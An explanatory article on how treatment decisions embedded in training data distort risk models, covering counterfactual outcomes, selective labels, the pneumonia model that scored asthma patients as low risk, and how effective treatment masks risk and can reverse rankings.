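# Risk prediction when past decisions changed the outcome

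## What a risk model learns from people who were already treated

A risk model is a formula that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate their chance of some bad event. Hospitals use such models to judge which patients may die of pneumonia, courts to judge which defendants may miss their trial, and child-welfare agencies to judge which children may come to harm. Developers build a model by collecting past cases with known outcomes and adjusting the formula so that its output matches those outcomes as closely as possible. The formula may be a short points table or a large neural network. Staff then enter a new case and act on the estimate, usually with more care or control when the risk is higher.

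A risk model is trained on past cases in which doctors, judges and social workers often acted before the outcome was settled. They admitted some patients, jailed some defendants and investigated some families, mostly in the hope of changing what would happen next. The recorded outcomes therefore reflect both a person's initial risk and what was done about it. A model can predict these outcomes very well and still produce harmful recommendations about whom to treat.

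### One patient, two possible outcomes

A 70-year-old man arrives at a hospital with pneumonia, and the doctor can either admit him or send him home with antibiotics. X stands for his recorded features, such as age, temperature and other illnesses. T is the treatment, 1 if the doctor admits him and 0 if he goes home. "Treatment" here means any decision that can change the outcome, including prescribing a drug, jailing someone or opening a child-welfare investigation. Y is the recorded outcome, 1 if he dies within a month and 0 if he lives.

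Two more symbols stand for what would happen under each decision. Y(1) is his outcome with treatment and Y(0) his outcome without it. Both belong to the same man on the same day, and at most one of them ever comes to light. If he enters the hospital and lives, then Y(1) = 0, and his file contains nothing about Y(0). He might have died at home, or he might have recovered there just as well. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, write the link between the three outcomes as

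Y = T · Y(1) + (1 − T) · Y(0)

so that T works as a switch between the two possible outcomes. The equation has an assumption built in, that a person's outcome depends on his own treatment and nobody else's. They find this reasonable for child-welfare investigations, since looking into one family will hardly affect another. It would fail for a vaccine, which also protects the neighbours.

The doctor would like to know the man's risk without treatment (the chance that Y(0) = 1 among people with his features) and his risk with treatment (the same for Y(1)). The first minus the second is the benefit of admission. A model fitted to recorded outcomes supplies neither risk. Let p(x) be the share treated among past patients with features x. Then the model estimates

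P(Y = 1 | X = x) = p(x) · P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = 1) + (1 − p(x)) · P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = 0)

In words, this is the average of the death rates among treated and untreated patients, weighted by the share of patients in each group. The identity follows from elementary probability, so it holds for any fitting method. A larger dataset or a better algorithm only gives a more precise estimate of the same average.

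Suppose a hospital has seen 100 patients with exactly this man's features. It admitted 80, of whom 4 died (5%), and sent 20 home, of whom 6 died (30%). Ten of the 100 died, so a good model trained on these records will predict a risk of 10%, which matches the death rate of neither group. Suppose a second hospital sees the same kind of patient and has equally good wards, but admits only 20 in 100. One of those 20 dies (5%), as do 24 of the 80 sent home (30%), so a model built there will predict 25%. The illness and the medicine are the same in both places, so the whole gap between 10% and 25% comes from past practice, meaning the usually unwritten rule each hospital used to decide whom to admit.

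Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call the mixture the risk "under current care" and stress that it holds only while doctors keep treating people as they did in the training data. This may be exactly what a hospital needs to forecast next year's deaths, but a doctor deciding whether to depart from current care needs a different number.

In *Prognosis in medicine*, Hilden and Habbema (1987) listed medical intervention among the basic components of a prognosis, along with patient data, outcomes, probabilities and the value people put on each outcome. They wrote that prognosis "cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action". On that view, "this patient has a 10% risk of dying" is incomplete without a statement of what the doctors will do. Nearly four decades later, van Geloven and colleagues cited the remark and found the misreading still widespread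 in models that clinicians use today.

Part of the reason may be that each field has its own name for the problem. In obstetrics it is called the treatment paradox, a term that appears in the subtitle of *Prediction models in obstetrics* (Cheong-See, Allotey and colleagues, 2016). *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term intervention effects, and *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) uses decision dependency. The similar-sounding "prediction paradox" refers to a later stage, when staff act on the predictions, care changes, and the predictions stop being true.

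### Missing, changed and wrongly measured outcomes

Two other faults in outcome data often turn up alongside this one, and writers sometimes run them together.

A decision can remove the outcome altogether. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the court never learns whether he would have come. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this fault in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A model of missed court dates learns only from the people whom judges released, so one of the two terms in the mixture formula is missing. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls having the same problem while advising a company that made small loans. He could check the model where it was stricter than the loan officers, because they had granted the loan and a repayment record existed, but not where it was more lenient, because no loan had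 been made.

Treatment can also change an outcome that still gets recorded. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous disorder of pregnancy in which blood pressure rises, yet one model of complications in women who had it did not select high blood pressure as a predictor. *The treatment paradox*, a set of project notes that draws on the work of Cheong-See and colleagues, says the likely reason is that doctors prevent the complication by promptly giving women with high readings drugs to lower their blood pressure, or by delivering the baby early. The best-known example of this problem is a pneumonia model that scored asthma patients as low risk. An analyst would see nothing wrong in such a dataset, because every patient has an outcome and it is recorded correctly, whereas selective labels leave blank cells that the analyst can count.

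Careless coding can replace missing outcomes with misleading data. If a clerk enters "no missed appearance" for every jailed defendant instead of leaving the outcome blank, detention will appear to be a sign of reliability.

The third fault is an outcome that measures the wrong thing. Zhang and Coston describe a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. Its cost predictions looked sound for both Black and White patients, but at the same score the Black patients were considerably sicker, because spending tracks need differently in the two groups. The treatment decision plays no part in this fault, so even a randomised experiment on treatment would not fix it. The decision can still interact with the fault, however. Guerdan and colleagues observe that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise his medical costs while improving his health,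 so the recorded outcome rises even though his medical need has fallen.

Guerdan and colleagues also use a thought experiment, the "oracle test", to help show which problems better prediction cannot fix. They imagine an oracle that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly, and ask what worries remain. For the man with pneumonia, the oracle predicts that he will live. That prediction may be right only because the doctor is about to admit him, and if the doctor sends him home because of it, he could die.

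A single dataset can have all three faults. Child-welfare hotlines receive reports of abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which reports to "screen in" for investigation. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) discusses outcomes that an agency might use a model to predict. One is re-referral, meaning a new call about the same child within, for example, six months. The agency has this outcome for every child, but an investigation may lead to services for the family that make a new call less likely, so the screening decision can affect the outcome. Re-referral is also a noisy measure of harm, because people report some children who are safe and miss some who are not, and they report poor families and families of colour more often than other families at equal risk. Another possible outcome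 is removal of the child from the home. Removal is more serious, but the agency sees it only for reports that call workers screened in, so it is missing for the rest.

### What the usual accuracy checks measure

Developers mostly judge a risk model by its calibration and its AUC. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed frequencies, so about 10 in 100 people given a 10% risk should have the event. AUC measures ranking, as the chance that the model scores a random person who had the event above a random person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that gives everyone the average risk is calibrated on the whole group but has an AUC of 0.5. Doubling every true risk would make a model badly calibrated, but it would still rank people as well as possible.

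Developers usually run both checks by comparing predictions with Y. The first hospital's model is therefore perfectly calibrated for this kind of patient, since it predicts a 10% risk and 10 in 100 die. If doctors sent all such patients home because of this prediction, and the 30% death rate at home held for all of them, 30 in 100 would die. The same model would look badly calibrated at the second hospital, where 25 in 100 would die instead of the predicted 10, even though the gap would not come from an error about how ill the patients were.

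AUC has the same problem. The QUiPP app estimates a pregnant woman's chance of giving birth too early from measurements that include the length of her cervix. *External validation of QUiPP App in three independent European cohorts* reports an AUC of 0.84 for the app's best model in one group of women and 0.74 in another. The study lists the treatment paradox as a limitation, because a short cervix is a strong warning sign that can prompt doctors to give progesterone, which lowers the risk and makes the sign look weaker than it is. Nobody can tell from the AUC alone how much of a lower figure is due to a worse model and how much to better treatment.

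### When records can reveal the risk without treatment

Some people in the files went untreated, and under two conditions their outcomes are enough to estimate everyone's risk without treatment.

The first is no unmeasured confounding. Among people with the same recorded features, treatment must have been unrelated to what would have happened without it (or with it, if that is the risk in question). In the example, 30% of the patients whom the hospital sent home died. If the doctors chose among the 100 more or less at random, 30% is a fair estimate for all of them. But if they kept in the patients who were struggling for breath, the 20 sent home were the sturdier ones. The other 80 might have died at a rate of 50% had they gone home, which would put the risk without treatment for the whole group at 46%. The records would look the same in either case. The error can also run the other way,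 if doctors send home dying patients whom a ward could not help.

Decision-makers often know more than the records show. Guerdan and colleagues give the examples of a physician with a new electrocardiogram and a social worker who has heard the caller's story over the phone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same concern about judges, who may act on information the algorithm doesn't have. The assumption can't be tested with the data, as Coston, Mishler and colleagues acknowledge. They defend it for their hotline data by arguing that the recorded variables capture most of what call workers use, which is a claim about how the office works and has to be judged on that basis.

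The second condition is overlap, which means that some people of every kind must have received each treatment option. If the hospital admitted every patient over 90, p(x) equals 1 for them, and the data contain no information about how such patients fare at home. Estimating only the risk without treatment requires only that some people of each kind went untreated. In the healthcare records that Zhang and Coston used, about 0.9% of patients were in the special care programme, so the records contain plenty of evidence about outcomes outside the programme but very little about outcomes inside it.

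Where both conditions hold, the estimate takes two steps:

P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x, T = 0) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = 0)

The first equality holds if there is no unmeasured confounding. The second follows from the switch equation, because the recorded outcome for untreated people is their outcome without treatment. Overlap ensures that there are untreated people from whom to calculate the right-hand side. The simplest form of the remedy is therefore to fit the model only to untreated people.

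This one-line change to a program is easy to overlook. Zhang and Coston asked large language models to write the code for risk models in child welfare, healthcare and job training. Five systems available in September 2026, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, wrote code to predict the outcome without treatment in 34 of 150 child-welfare responses, 3 of 150 in healthcare and 117 of 150 in job training. Many of the child-welfare responses mentioned the problem in their explanation but still fitted the model to treated and untreated cases together. When the prompt plainly described how the decision affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, the total rose from 154 to 448 of 450. The same systems always trained on untreated cases when the prompt simply told them to, but only 95 of those 450 responses named any assumption the answer depends on.

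## The pneumonia model that scored asthma patients as low risk

The asthma case comes from a research project in the 1990s. Doctors and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to lower the cost of treating pneumonia, which accounted for more than 900,000 US hospital admissions in 1987. Many people with mild pneumonia can recover at home on antibiotics, and most are more comfortable there. The group hoped to build a model to identify these patients, which doctors could consult when they were unsure whether to admit someone.

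### A model of hospital patients for decisions about home care

The group selected 14,199 adults with pneumonia from a commercial database of patients who entered 78 US hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. It trained its models on 9,847 of these patients and kept the other 4,352 for testing. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. The 46 available features included age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. The measurements were the most abnormal ones from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some were taken after treatment had begun.

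Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, trained a program that produces rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above a set level, predict low risk". When the program weighted missed deaths and false alarms equally, it classified 99% of the test patients as low risk. Its predictions were correct for 90% of patients because most patients live, but 422 of those it classified as low risk died. The doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group. To reach it, the researchers had to weight a missed death 30 times as heavily as a false alarm. The program then classified 1,521 patients as low risk, 35% of the test set, and 15 of them died. Accuracy fell to 45%, which the doctors could accept because a false alarm only meant an unnecessary hospital stay.

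*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the same patients. The methods included a neural network and logistic regression, the standard method in medical statistics, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Among the 30% of patients each model scored as safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

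All 14,199 patients were in hospital, so overlap fails completely, and the data contained no information about the risk at home.

Both teams acknowledged this. Ambrosino and colleagues labelled their predictions "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "home" and "admit". They assumed that hospital patients with a very low death rate would not die more often at home. Cooper and colleagues stated much the same assumption for individual patients, that someone with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home.

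The assumption is, in effect, that people who do well in hospital gain little from their care there. That is plausible for a healthy 25-year-old with a mild infection, but false for a patient who does well because of the care. Patients with a 1% death rate in hospital could have a death rate of 1.2% or 15% at home.

Cooper and colleagues wrote that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital. They thought such a trial would be unethical because it would send home some severely ill patients whom doctors would have admitted and who would have done better in hospital. They suggested instead randomly assigning doctors to receive the model's advice or not, while leaving every doctor free to admit anyone. The model would be considered useful if more of the patients whose doctors used it stayed at home, and if those doctors' patients had no more deaths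 or serious illness than the others. The team also planned to use a newer dataset that included people treated at home, and to model outcomes separately for home and hospital treatment.

### The rule about asthma

Two decades later a member of the group, Rich Caruana, described how the project had nearly gone wrong. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, the rule-writing program had produced the rule

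HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

which means that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the rule looked absurd, yet it matched the records. The explanation in the 2015 paper is that hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, and that the care there was effective enough to bring their death rate below everyone else's. Without hospital care, the paper adds, their risk would be much higher than average. A model that scored them as low risk could have recommended home treatment for people who were alive because of hospital treatment.

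The group was choosing a model for a clinical trial, and the neural network was the most accurate candidate. Caruana and colleagues report that its AUC on one dataset was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). In that paper, logistic regression reached 0.83 with 800 training patients but fell to 0.77 with 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its features. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the neural network led by only about 0.02. The group therefore gave up less accuracy by choosing logistic regression than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests.

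Caruana and colleagues ruled the network out because they worried that nobody could inspect it for other errors like the asthma one. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive intensive treatment, and the network might then score them as low risk. The asthma problem alone would not have ruled it out, since the group lists several possible repairs, such as retraining without asthma patients or recording all of them as deaths. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could see and change.

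The 2015 paper applied a newer kind of model to the same 14,199 patients. Its formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted chance of death and β₀ sets the average level. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The curves can take any shape, so the model can follow the data more closely than logistic regression (its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843). A doctor can still look at each curve and see how much it raises or lowers the score.

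The asthma pattern appeared again. Predicted risk also fell with chronic lung disease and with a history of chest pain, patterns the group had not noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since people with these conditions may get earlier and more care, but left this for further investigation. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) retells the story with heart disease in place of lung disease.

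Doctors' decisions can affect a model even when no treatment changes the outcome. In another curve, patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory test of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy.

### What an edit by hand repairs

The model adds up its terms, so an expert can change one without changing the rest. Caruana and colleagues propose either deleting the asthma term, so that asthma no longer affects the score, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

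The choice can change the predicted risk substantially. Suppose the model gives a woman with asthma a 5% risk of death, and the asthma term subtracts 0.5 from her log odds of dying. Deleting the term multiplies her odds by e^0.5, about 1.65, and raises her predicted risk to 8%. Changing the term from −0.5 to +0.5 raises it to 12.5%. The hospital records cannot be used to determine which figure is right for a woman treated at home, so the number has to come from medical judgement or other data.

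It also matters when the expert makes the change. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues listed removing the asthma feature as one way to repair a neural network, but in the slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) told developers to keep such features in the model. This is probably because asthma is correlated with other features. People with asthma wheeze more than other patients, so if the training data have no asthma column, the wheezing term will absorb part of the asthma effect and nobody will know to correct it. If asthma stays in during training, most of its effect collects in one term, which the expert can then edit. Some of the effect may still end up in other terms, because the Pittsburgh data included a count of each patient's diseases, and asthma was one of the ten conditions counted.

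An expert reviewing the model can correct only the effects that look wrong. Asthma stood out because the model treated it as lowering risk. Very low blood pressure raises the predicted risk, as doctors would expect. But doctors probably treat these patients intensively too, so their risk without treatment may be far greater than the curve shows, and an expert would see nothing odd in the curve.

Even a correct edit will tend to lower the model's scores on the usual accuracy checks, because the edited model fits the recorded deaths less closely.

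### How much of the story the evidence confirms

The asthma pattern is well supported, because the 2015 model reproduced it from the original data. The rule from the 1990s is harder to trace. The 2015 paper cites Ambrosino and colleagues for the rule-based method, but the example rules they print are about age, oxygen and blood pressure, not asthma. Cooper and colleagues describe a pool of 738 rules in 1997 and do not mention an asthma rule either.

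The 2005 study used the newer dataset, with 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax in Canada. Asthma was an available feature, but none of the program's 35 rules used it. Two other models in the study that selected their own features also left it out. This is only weak evidence that the pattern was absent from the newer data, because the training set was much smaller. Cooper and colleagues also predicted a different outcome, "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. A patient who survived because of intensive care could therefore still count as having a dire outcome.

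The intensive-care explanation has less support than the pattern itself. Caruana and colleagues state as fact that hospitals usually sent asthma patients to intensive care, but they give no figures on how many went, and none of the 46 features records it. Caruana was more cautious in 2017. He wrote that the doctors had called the pattern "probably" true, and that asthma patients probably entered hospital at once and "possibly" went to intensive care. He also gave a second cause, that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

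Some retellings describe harm that never happened. In *There is a blind spot in AI research* (*Nature*, 2016), Crawford and Calo wrote that the system "instructed doctors to send patients with asthma home". The group never used the neural network on patients, so no doctor received such an instruction. Crawford and Calo also refer to a single hospital that automatically sent asthma patients to intensive care, but the data came from 78 hospitals and the 2015 paper cites no such policy. They attribute the error to records in which asthma patients rarely appeared as needing further care. But the model predicted deaths, and the data included asthma patients with their outcomes correctly recorded. The problem was that those outcomes did not show how safe home care would be for them.

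### Do people with asthma die less often of pneumonia?

Studies of other patients can help show whether the pattern is general and which explanation fits best. In *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014) followed 4,079 people with pneumonia in Spain over 12 years, of whom 139 had asthma. The asthma patients died and needed mechanical ventilation about as often as the others, although they were nine years younger on average (57 against 66) and had less severe pneumonia on arrival. Both differences should have lowered their death rate, so a similar rate gives no sign that asthma protects patients. With only 139 asthma patients, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

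Younger age is a poor explanation for the 2015 result, because that model already had separate terms for age and for dozens of signs of illness. It could explain a lower death rate among asthma patients in a simple comparison that did not adjust for age.

A study of influenza patients provides a test of the intensive-care explanation. *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2013) covered 1,520 patients with the 2009 pandemic strain at 75 UK hospitals. Among those with asthma, 11.2% died or needed intensive care, compared with 19.8% of the rest. Because the study counted intensive care as a bad outcome, routinely sending asthma patients there would have raised their percentage rather than lowered it.

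MDedge's *Asthma blunted worst H1N1 outcomes*, a news report on what appears to be the same research, lists some likely reasons. Asthma patients did better if they entered hospital within four days of falling ill or took steroids, which reduce inflammation in the lungs. Among patients with asthma, 7.4% of those who used inhaled steroids died or needed intensive care, compared with 15.4% of those who did not use them. Patients who took inhaled steroids for other reasons did not benefit. Even after the researchers allowed for early admission and steroid use, the odds of a severe outcome were 45% lower with asthma. The evidence on steroids is mixed, since Terraneo and colleagues found that inhaled steroids made no difference to outcomes in asthma patients with pneumonia.

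*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compared intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 27 of 125 patients with stable asthma died (21.6%), compared with 801 of 2,327 without asthma (34.4%). Because all the patients were in intensive care, unequal access to it cannot explain that gap, although differences in age or general health might. Of the 17 patients having an asthma attack, 6 died, about the same rate as among patients without asthma. For COVID-19, *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* combined seven studies with 10,136 patients and found no clear difference in deaths between patients with and without asthma (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.10).

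These studies cover other illnesses and later decades, and none measures how people with asthma and pneumonia would do at home. They suggest that hospital patients with asthma often do as well as other patients or better, and that intensive care is not the only reason.

One such reason is that doctors may admit people with asthma more readily, as a precaution, which could lower their death rate in hospital even if everyone admitted received the same care. Suppose 100 people with asthma and 100 without all have pneumonia. In each group, half are mildly ill, with a 2% death rate in hospital, and half are severely ill, with an 18% death rate. Doctors admit everyone with asthma, and 10 of the 100 die. From the other group, they admit only the 50 who are severely ill, and 9 die. Among admitted patients, asthma seems to cut the death rate from 18% to 10%, although it has no effect on anyone's risk.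 A model can correct for this only as far as its features capture how ill each patient was.

Errors in diagnosis and medical records could have a similar effect. The Pittsburgh group selected patients by the hospital's diagnosis code and did not require an X-ray that showed pneumonia. Some patients may have had an asthma attack that a doctor mistook for pneumonia, and they may have been less likely to die. The database also recorded asthma as absent if a patient's notes did not mention it. If the sickest patients could not give a full medical history, some who had asthma would have been recorded as not having it.

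These explanations call for different edits to the model. If intensive care kept the asthma patients alive, the asthma term should be positive. If they were less ill when they arrived, the term should be close to zero, and a large positive value would lead hospitals to admit people who could have stayed at home. Raising the risk for asthma is the more cautious choice, since an unnecessary admission usually does less harm than a death at home, but the size of the increase is still a guess.

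### The severity index that came from the same data

Another model built from the database, the Pneumonia Severity Index, entered medical practice. Fine and colleagues published it in 1997, and it predicts death within 30 days from 20 features. Asthma is not one of them, so asthma itself does not change a patient's score.

Cooper and colleagues note that the index also predicted deaths well in the newer dataset, which included people treated at home. This is better evidence than the hospital data, but doctors had still chosen who went home, so good results among those people do not show that the patients kept in hospital would have done equally well at home.

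The 2005 study had the same difficulty with its best model, a neural network. The model recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and 5 of them had a dire outcome. However, 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital. The study's figures imply that 2 of the 262 patients treated at home had a dire outcome, as did 3 of the 132 treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues say they do not know how the 132 would have done at home, and assume that their outcomes would have been the same. Their estimate that the model could save the US about $1.5 billion a year depends on these patients, because they are the ones it would move out of hospital.

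A trial can avoid this assumption by recording what happens when doctors act on a score. The Pittsburgh group proposed such a trial in 1997, and Marrie and colleagues published a similar one in 2000, with 1,743 pneumonia patients. According to Cooper and colleagues, doctors who were given a model's predictions of death used fewer hospital resources, and their patients came to no harm. But Marrie and colleagues tested a whole treatment pathway, so the result does not isolate the effect of the score.

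In 2005 Carratalà and colleagues randomised the patients themselves to treatment at home or in hospital. They included only low-risk patients, which avoids most of the ethical objection from 1997. Treatment succeeded about as often in both groups.

These results support the 1997 assumption for low-risk patients on average, but they provide little information about patients with asthma. If asthma was as common in the trial by Marrie and colleagues as in the Spanish study, about 60 of the 1,743 patients had it, or roughly 30 in each half of the trial. Even if home treatment had tripled their risk of death from 1% to 3%, there would have been only about one expected death among 30 patients, too few to detect a difference.

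## How effective treatment hides risk and reverses rankings

Any effective treatment can make the people who receive it look safer than they are, and a little algebra gives the size of the error. Let r₀(x) be the risk without treatment among people with features x, r₁(x) their risk with treatment, and b(x) the benefit, r₀(x) − r₁(x). With no unmeasured confounding, untreated people in the records die at the rate r₀(x) and treated people at the rate r₁(x). The average that an ordinary model estimates then becomes

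recorded risk = p(x) · r₁(x) + (1 − p(x)) · r₀(x) = r₀(x) − p(x) · b(x)

The recorded risk is therefore lower than the risk without treatment by p(x) · b(x), the share of patients treated times the benefit of treatment. This difference is the masking. At the first hospital in the earlier example, doctors admitted 80% of the patients, and admission cut the risk from 30% to 5%. Masking was 0.8 × 25 = 20 percentage points, and subtracting it from 30% gives the 10% that the model predicted.

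The formula also holds when doctors choose patients by signs that never reach the records, as long as b(x) is the average benefit among treated patients. If the 80 admitted patients were the sicker ones and would have had a 50% risk at home, as supposed earlier, their average benefit is 45 points. Masking is then 0.8 × 45 = 36 points, which is the difference between a 46% risk without treatment and the same recorded 10%.

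*Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in programmes that house homeless people. A caseworker may give someone priority because of a difficulty that came up in conversation but was never recorded in the file. The standard corrections for past decisions estimate that person's risk from people with similar files who were not housed, most of whom did not have that difficulty. The resulting score gives too little priority to people whom caseworkers had reason to put first.

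### When the more endangered group scores lower

If masking lowered every score by the same amount, the order of patients would stay the same. The order can change when masking is larger for some groups than for others. Suppose group A has a higher risk without treatment than group B. The model will still score A as safer if

r₀(A) − r₀(B) < p(A) · b(A) − p(B) · b(B)

that is, if the gap between their risks without treatment is smaller than the gap in masking. Good medical practice tends to widen the gap in masking, because doctors aim effective treatment at the patients in most danger, who also have the most to gain.

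Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group and no unmeasured confounding.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 900 | 200 |
| Deaths among the treated | 45 (5%) | 16 (8%) |
| Deaths among the untreated | 30 (30%) | 96 (12%) |
| All deaths | 75 (7.5%) | 112 (11.2%) |

Without treatment, A's risk is 30% and B's is 12%. Treatment masks 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 points of A's risk and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points of B's, so the model learns a risk of 7.5% for A and 11.2% for B. Both figures match the records. A scores 3.7 points below B because the difference in masking, 21.7 points, is larger than the 18-point difference in untreated risk.

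Now suppose the hospital admits everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that such cut-offs are common. Groenwold, Moons and colleagues (2016) quote a European guideline on heart disease in *Explicit inclusion of treatment in prognostic modelling was recommended*. According to the guideline, patients above a 10% risk more often need drugs, but no threshold suits everyone.

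Under its new rule, the hospital admits all of group B, where 80 patients die, and sends all of group A home, where 300 die. The total is 380 deaths, compared with 187 under past practice. If the hospital had instead treated A and sent B home, 50 patients would have died in A and 120 in B, or 170 in total. That option needs 1,000 beds, the same number as the new rule and 100 fewer than past practice. The doctors had therefore been close to the best use of their beds. Their treatment had kept deaths in A low, so the model predicted low risk for A, and the new rule sent those patients home.

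Only a strong treatment can hide a large difference in risk. Suppose it removes the same fraction k of everyone's risk, so the recorded risk is r₀(x) · (1 − k · p(x)). The distortion is greatest if everyone in A receives the treatment and nobody in B does. Even then, A scores below B only if r₀(A) · (1 − k) < r₀(B). A drug that removes a quarter of the risk can reverse the two groups only if A's untreated risk is less than a third higher than B's. A treatment that removes 90% can hide a nearly tenfold difference.

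Coston and colleagues used a 90% reduction in a set of 100,000 artificial cases. On average the risk was 40% without treatment, but the recorded risk was only 17%. In one half of the data, they set each person's chance of treatment equal to his or her risk without it. The formula then gives a recorded risk of r₀ − 0.9r₀², which rises at first and later falls:

| Risk without treatment | Recorded risk |
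|---|---|
| 20% | 16.4% |
| 50% | 27.5% |
| 90% | 17.1% |

Someone who would almost certainly come to harm without treatment looks about as safe as someone with a 20% risk. In the other half of the data, people with the same risks were more likely to receive treatment. A person with a 50% risk without treatment has a recorded risk of 12.6% there, compared with 27.5% in the first half, although the untreated risk and the treatment are the same in both.

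Coston and colleagues also found signs of a reversal in real data, from more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They trained an ordinary model to predict a new call about the same child within six months, and a second model only on calls that workers had not investigated, to estimate the risk without an investigation. Then they compared families' scores by how far the agency had gone: no investigation, an investigation, services for the family, or removal of the child.

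The ordinary model rated more cases as high-risk among the uninvestigated calls than in any other group. The second model gave the highest scores to children whom the agency later removed, as one would expect. If the agency had investigated only the half of calls with the highest scores, it would have missed nearly half of those children using the ordinary model and 27% using the second. In predicting removal, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.62 for the second.

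Nobody knows what would have happened to these children without an investigation, so the comparison assumes that social workers are usually right about which families are in most danger. If they often removed children who were safe, agreement with their decisions would be poor evidence that a risk score is good. Still, masking is a plausible explanation for why a model would find the most high-risk cases among the calls that workers chose not to investigate.

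### From a low score to less treatment

The hospital in the example had an argument for its rule, which might run as follows:

1. The model accurately predicts how many patients die.
2. It predicts a low risk for group A, so few patients in A die.
3. Few of them would die without treatment either.
4. Doctors can therefore safely withhold treatment from A.

The first two statements are true, but the third is false, since 30% of A would die without treatment. The conclusion depends entirely on the third statement, regardless of how accurately the model predicts recorded deaths.

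Cooper and colleagues stated this premise in their 1997 pneumonia study, but other developers often don't. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* reviewed 33 papers presenting prognostic models for Covid-19. In 21 of them, the developers recommended using the model to decide whom to treat but had not done an analysis suited to that purpose.

The premise cannot be checked by collecting more test data from the same hospital. Another 1,000 patients from A, treated in the same way, would again produce about 75 deaths and confirm the first two statements. An analyst might also compare the death rates of treated and untreated patients, which are 5% and 30%. The difference looks like strong evidence that A needs treatment, but it could have another explanation.

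Suppose the treatment does nothing, and doctors sent home the 100 patients in A whom they considered beyond help. With or without treatment, 30% of those 100 would die, and 5% of the other 900. A's risk without treatment would then be 7.5%, as the model predicts, and the third premise would be true. The table of deaths would be the same in every cell. To tell the two situations apart, the analyst needs to know how the doctors chose whom to treat, or needs a trial that assigned treatment at random.

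The argument is much stronger if the model estimates the risk without treatment. As van Geloven and colleagues note, a patient whose risk would be low without treatment may not need it, whatever its effect. The third premise is then the model's prediction, which researchers can test in people who did not receive the treatment, provided they can account for how those people differ from those who did.

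A high score is no safer as a reason to treat someone more aggressively. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that the model has estimated the risk under current care, not under the more aggressive treatment. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* reviews a field in which most available models predict outcomes under observed care. It similarly warns that a high predicted risk does not establish that a particular therapy will help the patient.

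The treatment may even cause the high score. When a treatment does harm, b(x) is negative and the recorded risk is higher than the risk without treatment. Suppose 8% of a group would die without an operation and 14% would die with one, and surgeons have been operating on three-quarters of the group. The recorded risk is 8 + 0.75 × 6 = 12.5%. Under a rule that treats everyone above 10%, the whole group would now have surgery, and the death rate would rise to 14%. If surgeons had operated more often, the recorded risk would have been higher and the case for surgery would have looked stronger.

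### When an ordinary score is good enough

Masking is the share of people treated multiplied by how much the treatment reduces their risk, so it is small if either is small. Developers can therefore defend an ordinary model if few people received the treatment or if the treatment has little effect. A treatment cannot remove more risk than a person has, so masking is never more than p(x) · r₀(x). If 1% of a group received treatment, the recorded risk is at least 99% of what it would have been without treatment.

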